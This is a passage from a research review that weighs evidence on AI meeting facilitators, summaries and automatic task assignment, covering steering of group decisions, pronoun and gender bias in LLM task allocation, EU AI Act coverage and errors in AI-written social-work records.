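Parisi and colleagues write that the 5.5-point shift translated directly into the final payout. The payout table can't confirm this because it doesn't separate the rounds by facilitator. The Global Fund for Women received $712 from the second study, slightly more than the $698 it would have received from an equal split among all nine charities. This doesn't rule out steering, because the charity might otherwise have received more. If every group had equal weight, the two shifts together would have reduced its payout by about $65.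 That sum is small, but a company would probably want to know if the way an assistant summarised a meeting had moved 5.5% of a departmental budget.

It seems more likely than not that the facilitators changed some allocations, but the size of the effect is very uncertain. A replication that named the Global Fund for Women in advance and compared groups would remove much of the doubt.

### Whether restating a proposal makes it more influential

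Parisi and colleagues suggest that facilitators steer groups by restating the splits people propose. Restating an unusual proposal that might otherwise scroll out of view gives everyone a number to respond to, and the proposal seems more legitimate because a neutral party has repeated it. Anchoring worked the same way in the budget example, where restating Priya's 70% pulled her colleagues toward it.

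One published transcript shows how this might work. Three people, whom the software called Bear, Badger and Alligator, were dividing money between two animal charities and one for orphans. Bear proposed 40% for each animal charity and 20% for the orphans. Alligator had given the orphans nothing, but offered to change. Gemini restated both splits, and Bear then offered to move to 50% for each animal charity. Gemini asked whether everyone would accept 50/50/0 or wanted to argue for a small share for the orphans. Nobody mentioned Bear's original split again. Gemini repeated the 50/50/0 split in its next two messages, then declared a consensus less than three minutes after the discussion began.

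The transcript is consistent with the explanation but doesn't establish it. All three people favoured the animal charities from the start. Bear's offer came nine seconds after Gemini's message and 17 seconds after Alligator's, so Bear may have been replying to Alligator. The group could easily have reached the same split without Gemini.

A facilitator can also introduce its own numbers. In another transcript, GPT-5 mini offered three splits before anyone had proposed one, and two of the three participants later chose from its list. The facilitators in the second study had instructions not to introduce ideas, so this is less likely to explain the shifts there.

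Two of the results fit the restating explanation poorly. The principles-based facilitator had a larger effect on the Global Fund for Women than the summariser did (5.5 points versus 3.8). The difference could be chance, but if restating proposals were the main cause, one would expect the summariser to have the larger effect, because restating was mainly its role.

The researchers also found larger shifts for charities where people's allocations varied more. They take this as a sign that unusual proposals acted as anchors. But averages differ more by chance when the underlying numbers vary more, so the same pattern would appear even if the facilitators had no effect.

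Researchers could test this explanation as outlined for the budget example, by having the facilitator restate a randomly chosen proposal in each group. They could also give human facilitators the same task. Parisi and colleagues had no human facilitators, so their results can't show whether a human chair would have steered the discussion less. A chair who says "so Alligator suggests fifty-fifty" may influence the group just as much.

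### Feeling included and being heard

At the end of the second study, participants said which of the three rounds they preferred, and significantly favoured those with a facilitator. Many gave inclusion as a reason. The researchers counted 90 such comments about the summariser and 106 about the principles-based facilitator. One participant wrote that the summariser "made sure everyone was heard".

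Yet participation was no more equal with a facilitator, a pattern Parisi and colleagues call an illusion of inclusion. The variance in the number of messages per person was 2.22 without a facilitator, 2.39 with the summariser and 2.14 with the principles-based facilitator.

There was little inequality to correct, however. In rounds without a facilitator, each person sent about five messages on average, and a variance of 2.22 means people typically differed from their group's average by about one and a half messages. A much better test would be a meeting in which a director speaks for forty minutes and a junior colleague for two.

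The number of messages is also a poor measure of whether anyone listened. If a quiet participant makes one good suggestion, the facilitator restates it, and the group adopts it, the message count is the same as if everyone had ignored the suggestion. To measure influence, researchers could compare each person's first split with the group's final one and check whether quiet people's preferences counted for more when there was a facilitator.

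The ratings people gave straight after each round also complicate the idea of an illusion, because people didn't report feeling more heard with a facilitator. Agreement with "I felt heard and understood" averaged 4.5 out of 5 without a facilitator and 4.4 with either kind. They mentioned inclusion later, when they explained their preference, perhaps because the facilitator's efforts to include people were easy to remember.

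The paper also says that participants trusted the process more when there was a facilitator. This claim has little support, because the survey had no question about trust in the process and average satisfaction was 4.5 in all three conditions. The researchers counted 239 comments from people who preferred not to have a facilitator because their group already agreed, and 71 requests for the summariser to interrupt less.

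Those requests are understandable given how much the facilitators wrote. The summariser produced more words than the three participants combined. In the first study, GPT-5 mini wrote an average of 579 words per round, while the participants wrote 100 between them. A live recap beside the conversation may be less disruptive, since people can ignore it more easily than a message in their chat.

### Sharing more facts without making better choices

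The donation experiment can't show whether facilitators make decisions better or worse, because no split between charities is objectively right. Testing that requires a task such as a hidden profile, in which one option is best once the group has pooled its facts.

Alsobay and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind with an AI facilitator, involving 1,475 people in 281 groups. Groups of five had ten minutes to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. If each good fact about a city adds a point and each bad fact subtracts one, Eldoron scored 6, Myloria 2 and Cragnio 0. But each person saw only some of the facts, and those always made Myloria look best.

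Some groups had no help, and others saw a single message at the start encouraging them to share what they knew. A third set had a human facilitator, who was an ordinary participant, not a professional. The last set had GPT-4o as facilitator, posting about every 90 seconds. Both kinds of facilitator had instructions to make sure everyone contributed and to keep a running list of pros and cons, which made GPT-4o's job similar to writing a live recap. Neither had any facts about the cities beyond what the group mentioned.

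Groups with the AI facilitator mentioned 2.9 more of the 30 facts than groups with no help, a difference of 0.61 standard deviations. They also mentioned about 2.5 more than groups with a human facilitator. But they did not choose the best city more often.

| | Groups | Everyone shared at least one fact | Facts mentioned favoured the best city | Group chose the best city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help | 70 | 39% | 60% | 31% |
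| One message | 71 | 44% | 48% | 21% |
| Human facilitator | 70 | 47% | 47% | 30% |
| AI facilitator | 70 | 61% | 63% | 23% |

The differences in the last column are not statistically significant. The data are consistent with the AI facilitator causing anything from a drop of about 23 points to a rise of about 7, compared with no help. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small benefit or a substantial harm, but a large benefit is unlikely.

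The results in the second column suggest that AI facilitation can produce real inclusion rather than an illusion of it. The AI facilitator addressed individuals in 68% of its messages, for example by saying that it had not heard from someone, compared with 25% for human facilitators. The least talkative members contributed more new facts, probably because the AI addressed individuals more often. Participants rated the AI as better than the human facilitators at drawing out and combining information, but more distracting.

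The third column helps explain why the extra facts didn't lead to better choices. Without help, 60% of groups mentioned enough facts for Eldoron to come out ahead on points. The AI facilitator raised this to only 63%, because many of the additional facts did not change which city was ahead. If every group had chosen the city that scored highest on the facts it mentioned, AI facilitation would have raised the success rate by only three percentage points.

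Groups also gave some facts more weight than others. Alsobay and colleagues estimated how a group's choice depended on the points each city earned in discussion. An extra point for Eldoron multiplied the odds of choosing it over Myloria by about 1.5, while an extra point for Myloria roughly halved them. At those rates, a facilitator that drew out one more good fact about each city would reduce the odds of choosing Eldoron by about 29%. Groups that already preferred Myloria may have mentioned more of its good points, which could explain some of this imbalance, so the estimate doesn't show the effect of adding a fact. Still, it suggests that a balanced list of pros and cons won't necessarily overcome the preference people arrived with.

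Groups may also have had too little time to think. The AI sent about seven messages, averaging 79 words each, compared with 9 for human facilitators. Participants had to read about 550 words of facilitation in ten minutes while also writing their own messages and consulting their own facts.

In a smaller experiment, reported in *The Impact of AI Agents as Participants in Group Decision-Making*, Hsu (2026) gave teams of three an AI that asked questions, one that integrated what people had said, one that did both, or one that stayed silent. Teams with the silent AI chose correctly most often. The questioning AI got people to reveal more of the facts that only they knew, but they felt less in control and made worse decisions. The integrating AI, the closest of the four to a meeting summary, made teams feel helped but didn't improve their choices. Combining the two roles offset some of the drawbacks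 of questioning.

Hsu attributes the harm from questioning to the mental effort of handling more facts without help combining them. This is plausible, but the study is a master's thesis, and Hsu lists the influence of people who preferred the right option from the start as a limitation. If the teams with the silent AI happened to include more of these people, those teams would have had an advantage unrelated to the AI.

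### When the AI supplies the missing facts

Zercher and colleagues tested an AI that contributed its own facts to the discussion. They asked 215 students in 81 teams to choose the best of four candidates for an airline pilot job. The best candidate had seven good attributes and three bad ones, and each of the others had four good and six bad. Team members talked face to face for up to 30 minutes and could type questions to Alex, a chatbot that ran on GPT-3.5.

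| Team | Number of teams | Facts held by one member that came up | Chose the best candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 25 | 39% | 28% |
| Three people and an AI with all the facts | 28 | 79% | 68% |
| Two people and an AI with one member's facts | 28 | 58% | 29% |

Teams without an AI did little better than random guessing, which would succeed 25% of the time. The AI with all the facts more than doubled the success rate. Across the three conditions, the effect size was medium to large (φ = 0.38, where 0 means no association and 1 means a perfect one).

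Teams that used the AI with one member's facts also mentioned many more of the scattered facts than teams of three people did, but were no more accurate. The AI recommended one of the wrong candidates because its own facts favoured that candidate. Teams often questioned it and rejected its advice, but most then returned to their preferences from before the discussion. In all eight teams that chose correctly, at least one person had favoured the best candidate from the start. The comparison is imperfect because the teams with the AI had only two people, so fewer humans could remember facts or disagree.

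The success of the fully informed AI doesn't show that recaps would help, because the AI had two advantages that a recap lacks. First, it had facts that nobody had mentioned, while even a perfect recap of the average three-person discussion would have contained only 39% of the facts that one person held. Second, it recommended a candidate, and the researchers had given it the rule that defined the best one. Its teams could get the right answer just by accepting its advice, and 79% of them chose the candidate it suggested.

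Even so, the facts may have helped. Of the 22 teams that got the fully informed AI to list all its facts, 18 chose correctly, compared with one of the six that did not. Teams chose what to ask, so the more careful ones may have both requested the full list and reasoned better. The students also had to memorise their facts beforehand and couldn't use other tools during the discussion, which made a written list especially useful. To find out how much the AI contributed, researchers could give some teams the same facts on paper.

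When a chatbot shares facts may also matter. In *It depends on the timing* (Yan and Gurkan, 2023), 47 teams of four ranked five energy drinks by likely profit in a 15-minute video call. A chatbot posted three important facts that not every team member had, one every two minutes, starting either at the beginning of the call or halfway through. Teams could score up to 12 points for their ranking, and a random ranking would average 4. Teams that got the facts early averaged 8.24, and those that got them late averaged 6.54, a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations.

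The statistics for this result contain an error. The paper reports an F value of 38.06 with a p-value of 0.01, but an F value that large would give a far smaller p-value. The published averages and standard deviations imply an F value of about 5 and a p-value of about 0.03, which is reasonable evidence of a difference but much weaker than an F value of 38.06 would be.

Yan and Gurkan propose that the chatbot set an early example that encouraged people to share their own facts. In the first half of the discussion, teams with the chatbot used more analytical language than teams that had not yet received it. But the software measured the kinds of words people used, not how many facts they shared, and teams with the chatbot also had the facts it supplied to analyse.

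Another, simpler explanation is that teams in the early condition had 11 minutes to use the chatbot's last fact, while teams in the late condition had three and a half. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving the late teams 11 minutes after the last fact as well. The experiment also had no teams without a chatbot, so it can't show whether the late facts helped at all. The chatbot followed the researchers' script, so the result concerns the timing of information and not the abilities of an AI.

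If people mainly need time to use the facts, a reminder posted just before a meeting ends, like Facilitator's, may come too late for them to consider an overlooked point. Posting the notes earlier would give them longer to act on a forgotten safety certificate, but it would also expose them to any misleading emphasis while they are still forming their preferences.

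## Tests of automatic task assignment: who is given which work

In the hidden-profile experiments, researchers decided which facts each person held. At work, what each person knows depends partly on which tasks they are assigned. For example, the person who calls a supplier learns the price, and everyone else knows only what that person reports. Software that assigns the call can therefore affect a later decision even if the meeting summary is entirely accurate.

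Task routing is the automatic choice of which person or agent receives a task, question or notification. Tests with language models have found that a person's pronouns, gender and country can affect the work they get, but these tests did not involve working teams. In experiments with real workers, people in an Alibaba warehouse worked faster when a machine appeared to hand out the work, but an algorithm at a Peruvian government agency seemed to assign cases less well than managers did.

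### Recording, inferring and choosing an owner

When Serena says "I'll finish the slides", the software only has to record her as the task's owner. Even this can fail if it confuses the speakers. Such errors mostly affect which proposals get carried out. If the list names someone who never agreed to make the slides, the slides may not be ready when the group meets to approve the plan, and a plan that everyone supported can lapse.

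If nobody offers to call the supplier, the assistant may infer who should do it. Suppose it picks Priya because she talked most about suppliers. She makes the call, learns that prices will rise in June, and decides how much of what she learned to report. If each person again has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact they know, the price rise has a 50% chance of coming up in the next meeting. If Tom had also joined the call, the chance would be 75%.

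Software can also assign tasks by estimated skill or workload, whether or not anyone volunteers. This method could have the widest effects, because the same estimates can determine dozens of assignments. Someone who keeps getting design work will probably attend the design reviews, and colleagues will ask them design questions. If the software keeps assigning a person to take minutes, they will hear much of the discussion but may rarely be consulted.

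These links to later decisions are inferred from how groups use information. The experiments below measured who got which tasks, how fair people thought the assignments were and how much work they finished. They did not measure the teams' later decisions.

### How a sensible rule keeps the better designer away from design

Suppose software scores two colleagues from 0 to 1 on two tasks. Ana scores 0.9 on taking minutes and 0.8 on design. Ben scores 0.4 on minutes and 0.75 on design. The software gives each of them one task, choosing the assignment with the highest total score.

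| Assignment | Minutes | Design | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana takes minutes, Ben designs | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.65 |
| Ben takes minutes, Ana designs | 0.40 | 0.80 | 1.20 |

Ben gets the design work although Ana is the better designer. Ana leads by 0.5 on minutes and only 0.05 on design, so the team loses much less by having Ben design than by having him take minutes. The rule would give design to Ana only if it counted more than ten times as much as minutes. Without the limit of one task each, Ana would get both, for a total of 1.70.

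Now suppose people improve with practice, and after each round a person's score on the task they did moves a tenth of the way toward 1. After three rounds, Ben's design score is 0.82 and Ana's is still 0.80. The gap between the two assignments has grown from 0.45 to 0.54. A manager who checks the records will see that Ben has done all the design work and is now the better designer, but he is better only because of the earlier assignments.

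The rule can also preserve a mistake. If Ben's 0.4 comes from one bad meeting and he would normally score 0.9 on minutes, the best assignment would be Ben on minutes and Ana on design, for a total of 1.70. But the software never assigns Ben minutes again, so his score is never corrected. Swapping the tasks one round in five would produce the missing evidence. If the original scores were right, the swaps would lower the average total by about 5%.

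### What language models do with pronouns and countries

A general language model that assigns tasks may have no skill scores, only names, job titles and a few lines about each person. It may then rely on associations between kinds of people and kinds of work.

Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026), in *Once Upon a Team*, tested automatic task assignment with the profiles of 1,000 real developers on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They formed 100 groups of ten, with two people each from the United States, the United Kingdom, Brazil, India and Nigeria. Then they asked GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek Chat to pick six people from each group and give each one a task from a list of 56. Each model did this ten times per group, for a total of 3,000 team decisions. All three were low-cost models, and their makers have since released much stronger ones.

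People who listed their pronouns as they/them fared worst. The researchers adjusted for features of each biography, such as its length and the programming languages it mentioned. After that adjustment, with GPT-4o-mini and Claude, the odds of selection for they/them candidates were about 0.03 times the odds for he/him candidates. With DeepSeek the ratio was 0.17. For someone who would otherwise have a 60% chance of selection, the average here, those ratios mean a chance of around 4% or 20%.

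Other effects were much smaller. Candidates who listed she/her pronouns had lower odds of being picked only with GPT-4o-mini, where a 60% chance would fall to 54%. Nigerians had higher odds than Americans with all three models, and a 60% chance would rise to between 68% and 70%. This contradicts the statement in the paper's introduction that Nigerians were less likely to be picked.

These smaller effects are also less certain than the published significance tests suggest. The narrow margins of error imply that the analysis counted all ten repetitions as independent observations, but a model that sees the same ten profiles again will often pick the same people. If every repetition gave the same result, the true margins would be about 3.2 times wider (√10). The they/them effect would still be clearly significant with those wider margins, but the she/her effect and the Nigerian advantage would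 not.

The results for tasks do not follow a simple stereotype. With all three models, women (strictly, people who listed she/her) were less likely than he/him candidates to get organisational tasks relative to coding, with ratios of 0.66, 0.19 and 0.24. With DeepSeek and Claude, they were also less likely to get clerical tasks relative to coding, which doesn't fit well with the paper's conclusion that the models steered women toward supportive work and men toward technical work. Parziale and colleagues also describe an earlier audit by Treude and colleagues, in which a model associated requirements gathering with "he" only 6% of the time, but in the newer audit all three models gave women less of that work relative to coding. A company can't assume it knows which tasks its own tool will tend to give to women or to men.

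GPT-4o-mini and Claude picked Nigerians for a team more often than Americans but were less than half as likely to give them organisational tasks relative to coding. The person who organises a project often sets its agenda, so who gets which tasks could affect the team's decisions more than who is picked.

Because the profiles belonged to real people, those who list they/them may differ from others in ways the researchers did not measure. In another earlier audit, Nakano and colleagues changed only a candidate's location and found that this could affect whether ChatGPT recruited the candidate. That is better evidence that the location itself made the difference.

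### When simulated colleagues divide the work

*Towards Implicit Bias Detection and Mitigation in Multi-Agent LLM Interactions* (Borah and Mihalcea, 2024) used 111 scenarios, written by GPT-4, in which gender bias might arise. Each has three or four invented characters and the same number of tasks. In one, Rachel, Alex, James and Lily have to run a school computer lab. Two tasks involve fixing computers, and the other two involve the sign-in sheet and the schedule. The models received no information about the characters except their names and genders.

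The researchers called an assignment stereotypical if the "male" tasks went mainly to men and the "female" tasks mainly to women, anti-stereotypical if the reverse happened, and neutral if each kind of task was split evenly between men and women. If someone assigned four tasks at random to two men and two women, a sixth of the assignments would be stereotypical, a sixth anti-stereotypical and two-thirds neutral. When GPT-4 made the assignments alone, 71% were stereotypical and 1% anti-stereotypical.

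Borah and Mihalcea then had a separate copy of the model play each character. The agents each proposed an assignment, discussed the proposals for two rounds and gave a final answer. The table shows the share of stereotypical assignments minus the share of anti-stereotypical ones, so random assignment would score about zero.

| Model | One model alone | Agents before discussion | Agents after discussion |
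|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.55 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.52 |

The paper emphasises that discussion increased the bias for all three models, though barely for Mistral. But the GPT-4 agents were still less biased after their discussion than GPT-4 was alone, so having a single model assign all the work isn't necessarily safer. This will matter more if agents that stand in for absent people start agreeing on tasks among themselves. Training the models further on examples and prompting them to reflect on their choices each reduced the bias, and combining the two worked best.

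GPT-4 wrote the tasks to bring out stereotypes, and the models were given almost no information except gender, so the 71% doesn't estimate how often a meeting assistant would stereotype a real team. In a real meeting, Rachel might have mentioned that she repaired the network last week. She could also refuse the sign-in sheet or swap with Alex, and many products wait for someone to accept a task before adding it to a shared list.

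Invented characters also never do the work, so these audits can't show whether a biased assignment makes the work worse or later reduces Rachel's influence. The GitHub audit has the same limit because it put real developers on invented teams. Neither audit gave the same choices to human managers, who may have their own stereotypes. A more realistic test would use recordings of meetings in which nobody volunteers for a task, change the speakers' names and pronouns, and count how often the suggested owner changes.

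### Workers may prefer a machine that changes nothing

*The Impacts of Algorithmic Work Assignment on Fairness Perceptions and Productivity* (Bai, Dai and colleagues, 2022) reports a 15-day experiment at an Alibaba warehouse with workers who collect products from the shelves according to a "pick list". Half of them, chosen at random, got their lists from a machine. The other half got them from a person who secretly followed the same algorithm (Olin Blog, Washington University's business school).

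Workers who dealt with the machine rated the process about one standard deviation fairer and picked 16% to 18% more efficiently. The effects lasted beyond the first day, and a second experiment with different warehouse workers replicated the main results.

According to Delve's *The trust-building power of task-assignment algorithms*, Bai attributes the gain to the workers' belief that the procedure was fair. A worker who gets a long list from a person may suspect that the person gave a friend a short one. Better matching of workers to lists can't explain the gain, because the assignment rule was the same for both groups.

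This benefit is real, but it doesn't depend on the algorithm being good. If office workers react the same way, they might question a stereotyped task list less when software produces it than when their manager does. But they might react differently, because pick lists are much alike, whereas an office worker may care a great deal about getting the design work instead of taking the minutes. In a study of teams that included an AI agent, Claure and colleagues found that people's sense of fairness did not depend significantly on whether a human or an agent allocated the tasks.

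A laboratory experiment suggests another reason the source of an assignment could matter. In *(De)motivational effects of feeling (dis)trusted* (Abraham and Krcal, 2026), two workers shared responsibility for a manager's earnings unequally. Workers made less effort when the manager had chosen to give them the smaller share than when a random device had done so, although their own wages were the same either way. Assignment software might soften this reaction by seeming impersonal, but if it ranks people by skill, it evaluates them in a way a random device does not, and Ana could reasonably take her exclusion from design as a judgement of her work.

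### Managers knew things the algorithm did not

An experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency changed how cases were assigned, whereas the warehouse experiment changed only who appeared to apply the rule. The agency had a large backlog of cases against companies and had hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear it. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, followed 1,405 cases and 95 analysts. Managers assigned cases to 39 of the analysts, and an algorithm assigned cases to the other 56.

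The algorithm accounted for each case's complexity, its legal deadline, the expected time for each stage and each analyst's capacity. It first drew up a list of cases for every analyst. The agency then erased the lists for the 39 analysts and asked managers to assign those cases, so managers and the algorithm assigned similar cases.

Analysts finished 44.1% of manager-assigned cases and 37.8% of algorithm-assigned cases by the end of 2023. After adjusting for differences in cases and analysts, the researchers estimated that the algorithm reduced on-time completion by 5 percentage points. The result is significant only at the 10% level, and the data are consistent with anything from a drop of about 10 points to no effect. Fines and appeals did not differ detectably between the two groups, so there is no sign that managers' teams worked faster by being careless.

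Managers seem to have done better by matching people to cases. When managers assigned the work, experienced analysts were 15 percentage points more likely than others to get a complex case, compared with 3 points under the algorithm. The estimated harm from the algorithm was under 1 point for simple cases and about 9.5 points for complex ones. That difference is also significant only at the 10% level, so this explanation is plausible but not established. Managers may also have done unusually well because they had fewer analysts to consider than usual.

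The agency might have closed the gap by having the algorithm consider analysts' experience. But new analysts would then have received few complex cases to learn from, as in the Ana and Ben example.

Some hope automatic assignment will prevent favouritism. The Peruvian algorithm evened out workloads, but it was no more helpful in teams where workloads were more unequal. Ferreira and Cermeño León cite research on cash transfers and other public programmes in which limiting officials' discretion helped by curbing favouritism and other abuses. Whether software assigns work better than a manager probably depends on whether the manager uses discretion to match people to the right work or to favour friends.

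The researchers also displayed a suggested completion date on some randomly chosen cases, which raised on-time completion by about 4 points, again significant only at the 10% level. The benefit appeared mainly among cases that managers had assigned. Analysts may have finished more work overall or put dated cases ahead of undated ones. If the dates that an assistant adds to action items only change the order of work, they help some proposals get carried out by delaying others.

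None of the analysts worked under a system in which software suggested an owner for each task and a manager could change the suggestion. Many meeting tools work more like this, and managers could use what they know to correct the suggestions, provided they don't accept them automatically.

### Sharing out the good tasks

A system can't give each person the task they do best when two people are best at the same one. Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, studied this situation in a virtual bakery, where a simulated robot told two people which cookies to decorate. Both people were best at decorating with whole letters because it was faster than building the letters from small squares.

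Two versions of the robot assigned tasks in simulated teams. One maximised output. The other gave output 70% of the weight and fairness 30%, where fairness meant balancing how much each person liked their tasks against their skill. In these teams, the more skilled person disliked the task they were best at, while the less skilled person liked theirs. The output-maximising robot always gave the more skilled person their best task and never gave the less skilled person theirs. The balanced robot gave the less skilled person their best task about 34% of the time.

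Seven people then tried both versions of the robot with a computer-controlled teammate they believed was human. Teams completed an average of 16.3 cookies with the output-maximising robot and 14.5 with the balanced one, or 11% fewer. Participants rated the two about equally fair overall, at 4.9 and 5.0 out of 7. Of the four who said which version they would want next time, two chose each.

Seven participants are too few to show much, and all seven played the more skilled member. The teammate who never got its best task was a computer program, so the study could not measure whether that member found the allocation fair. Chang and colleagues describe an experiment by Claure and colleagues that asked both stronger and weaker players. When weaker players got at most a quarter of the playing time, they thought the allocation was unfair, while stronger players thought it was fair. When the limit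 was a third, both groups thought it was fair. A company that surveys only its best performers about a task-assignment tool could easily miss that others find it unfair.

### What the EU AI Act covers

The EU's AI Act treats some task-assignment software as high-risk. Point 4 of Annex III in the text adopted in 2024 lists systems intended for decisions "to allocate tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits or characteristics". It also lists systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. Providers of high-risk systems have to manage risks and design the systems so that people can oversee them, and employers have to inform workers before using one.

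These duties do not seem to apply yet and will very likely start on 2 December 2027. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Commission proposed a delay to December 2027, according to Biometric Update's *EU publishes digital omnibus leaving AI Act future uncertain*. The law firm A&O Shearman (2026) reported that Parliament and the Council both favoured 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems, and Iason (2026) gives the same date, citing a Council publication from May. Both reports predate the final regulation amending the Act, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 (marked-up text from the law firm Osborne Clarke, 2026).

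Whether a meeting tool falls under point 4 depends on what its provider intends it to do and how it chooses who gets each task. The table gives an unofficial reading of how the 2024 wording applies to some examples.

| What the tool does | Does point 4 cover it? |
|---|---|
| Records that Serena offered to make the slides | Probably not, because Serena made the choice |
| Leaves the owner blank for someone to fill in | Probably not |
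| Gives a task to whoever has the fewest open tasks | Unclear, since the number partly reflects how fast people work |
| Names Tom because he usually handles supplier calls | Probably, because it relies on his past behaviour |
| Ranks staff by scores from their previous work | Yes, and the scoring may be covered as well |

The 2024 text exempts systems that perform only a narrow procedural or preparatory task and pose no significant risk, unless they profile people. A plain note-taking tool could qualify if it needed an exemption, but a tool that builds a skill score for each employee almost certainly could not, even if a manager approves every assignment.

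A customer could also turn a note-taking product into one that assigns work by past performance, for example by telling a Zoom workflow to "send each new task to whoever has done this kind of work best". Under the 2024 text, a company takes on the provider's duties if it changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes the system high-risk.

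## Workplace evidence: use, errors and attempts to influence AI meeting notes

Most experiments on AI summaries are short, and participants have no reason to look at the record again. At work, people may rely on a recap for months and may want their own view to appear in it. Workplace studies can detect these influences, but most use interviews or surveys, so they can describe the errors people noticed but not how often a recap changed a decision.

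### What employees changed in recaps of their own meetings

Asthana and colleagues had seven Microsoft employees try the prototype on meetings from one or two weeks earlier. Five of the seven meetings were for research, mostly between interns and mentors, so they probably involved few contested decisions. In 90-minute video interviews, the researchers asked each person to add anything missing, fix mistakes and delete anything irrelevant.

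Participants added tasks that mattered to them personally, discussions they wanted to remember, and details missing from other notes. One participant's group had talked at length before choosing a smaller dataset, but the list of highlights left out that discussion. When editing, five people added context, such as noting that somebody had shown something on screen. Three made major changes, such as rewording a task to make it easier to act on, and four reordered the notes. Participants were more cautious about deleting. Some said they might delete finished tasks, others redundant or wrong ones, and one worried about removing "something that is important to others".

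Missing notes were harder to deal with than wrong ones. Four people added a note or task to the highlights, but three of them had to go back to the full transcript to think of one. This resembles the flight simulator experiment, in which training helped crews reject wrong instructions but didn't help them notice events the aid had missed. Six of the seven were comfortable adding or editing notes even when they were unsure or didn't clearly remember the meeting. Some of their changes may have introduced errors, but the study didn't measure whether editing made the recaps more accurate.

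Four people found that the recap used the wrong pronoun for them, an error that happened more often with non-Western names. One considered it minor, while others felt uncomfortable. Wrong pronouns could also affect who gets work if software later assigns tasks from the recap, because pronouns strongly affected the language models' choices in the GitHub audit.

Five participants wanted the whole team to edit one shared copy of the recap, treating it as a draft for the group to agree on. They thought this would let everyone see changes, agree on the most important tasks, and find out whose work had to come first. But the researchers interviewed people one at a time and never watched a team edit a recap together. They also asked participants for every kind of correction, so the study can't show how often people would make one unprompted. One participant would correct a recap only if that took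 less time than starting from scratch, and would otherwise probably stop using the tool.

### Engineers whose meetings mostly had no minutes

In a somewhat larger trial, described in *AutoMeet*, Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado (2025) offered engineers in automotive research and development two prototypes to test on real meetings. One used GPT-4o to summarise recordings, and the other was a chatbot that used the collected summaries to answer questions. The team received 42 survey replies, although many people skipped some questions.

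The engineers estimated that 38.5% of their meetings produced minutes, and they expected a complete version of the system to raise this to 54.7%. When a meeting had no minutes, it was most often because nobody had time to write them. Since most of their meetings had no human-written minutes, an AI recap could be worth having even with some mistakes, but people who disputed a mistake would have only their memories or personal notes as evidence.

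Twelve people gave the summaries an average rating of 2.58 on a scale from 1 (very good) to 6 (very bad). They liked the clear action points but thought a human expert would write better summaries. The underlying transcripts were poor, with word error rates from 23% to 65%. In one case the software wrote "centering" for "sintering", a way of making solid parts from powder. An engineer who attended would recognise the mistake, but someone who later searched the summaries for "sintering" might miss that meeting.

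The engineers also estimated that full use of the system would let them cancel about a fifth of their meetings. If they did, people would get more of their information from recaps and have fewer chances to correct each other's understanding of the previous meeting. The engineers were guessing about a system that did not yet fully exist, and the survey did not track who opened a summary, corrected it or acted on it.

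Studies of larger deployments have mainly measured time saved. HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) describes a study of five hospitals in which the doctors who used AI note-taking software the most saved more than half an hour a day. It also quotes a psychotherapist whose colleagues end up correcting the notes because the software misses emotional tone. The psychotherapist explained that with a manic patient, how something is said can matter more than what is said. A meeting assistant could similarly fail to record a colleague's obvious reluctance.

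### Errors in social-work records

British social workers use AI tools to turn recorded visits and meetings into case notes, which other people use to make decisions about someone's care. According to a lecture published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), family court documents frequently contain AI-generated content, partly because social workers use these tools. There is more evidence about errors in social work than in office meetings, and the consequences can be much more serious.

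The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, conducted 39 interviews in England and Scotland. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with council managers and technical experts. Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the institute, described the results in a webinar, CELCIS's *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*

In the most alarming error they found, an AI-generated record described a person as having symptoms of suicidal ideation, which nobody had mentioned in the conversation. The social worker noticed and removed the passage before the record reached the council's system. Retellings can leave out this correction, as Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* does, which makes the case easy to mistake for a confirmed harm.

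Interviewees also reported wrong names in care records, and documents in which remarks about the weather or a pet obscured a child's distress at fights between parents. One interviewee called a tool's language about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time correcting it.

No interviewee reported uncorrected errors in their own records, but some worried that they were seeing them in colleagues' work. It seems likely that some interviewees overestimate their own checking, since they can't know about the errors they missed. A less likely explanation is that people who agreed to an interview may be unusually careful. Some checked line by line and saved no time, while others spent about two minutes looking for glaring mistakes, which is enough time to read perhaps 500 words but not to compare them with a transcript.

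Bruff said nobody knows how often these errors reach official records, because councils mostly evaluate the tools by the time they save. For example, Stephen Morgan, head of social work at Dumfries and Galloway Council in Scotland, told the same webinar that staff in a pilot saved up to nine hours a week on average. He also believes records have become more detailed and accurate, but gave no figures for accuracy. The council requires staff to edit every note. About 300 of the 1,100 people it trained use the tool regularly.

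The tools may improve the conversations themselves. Some of Morgan's staff said they used to spend 30% to 40% of the time in complex meetings writing things down. Social workers in the institute's interviews said they felt more present when they didn't have to take notes. If people use the time they save to ask another question, a decision could improve even though the record contains a few new errors.

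The clearest documented consequence comes from a court case involving AI drafting. In *Cornwall County Council v M*, an independent social worker wrote expert reports for an English family court considering the care of three children. The Transparency Project's *How far can CoPilot be used in writing social work assessments* (2026) quotes passages in which Microsoft's Copilot commented on its own drafting, including one that described a version as "more likely to withstand cross-examination". The social worker had apparently not removed these comments before submitting the reports.

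The social worker told the court that AI had generated one entire report from her notes, but maintained that the conclusions were her own. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Court Gives Little Weight To Expert Evidence* (2026), the court placed no significant weight on her evidence, partly because of the AI use and partly because it lacked rigour and clarity. Unreviewed AI text therefore helped to discredit an expert in a case about children. That does not mean that the AI invented a fact or that the court decided wrongly about the children.

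The judge saw no significant problem with using Copilot to transcribe conversations, noting that the tool was closed and secure. Those features address confidentiality, but they would not have prevented the invented passage about suicidal ideation.

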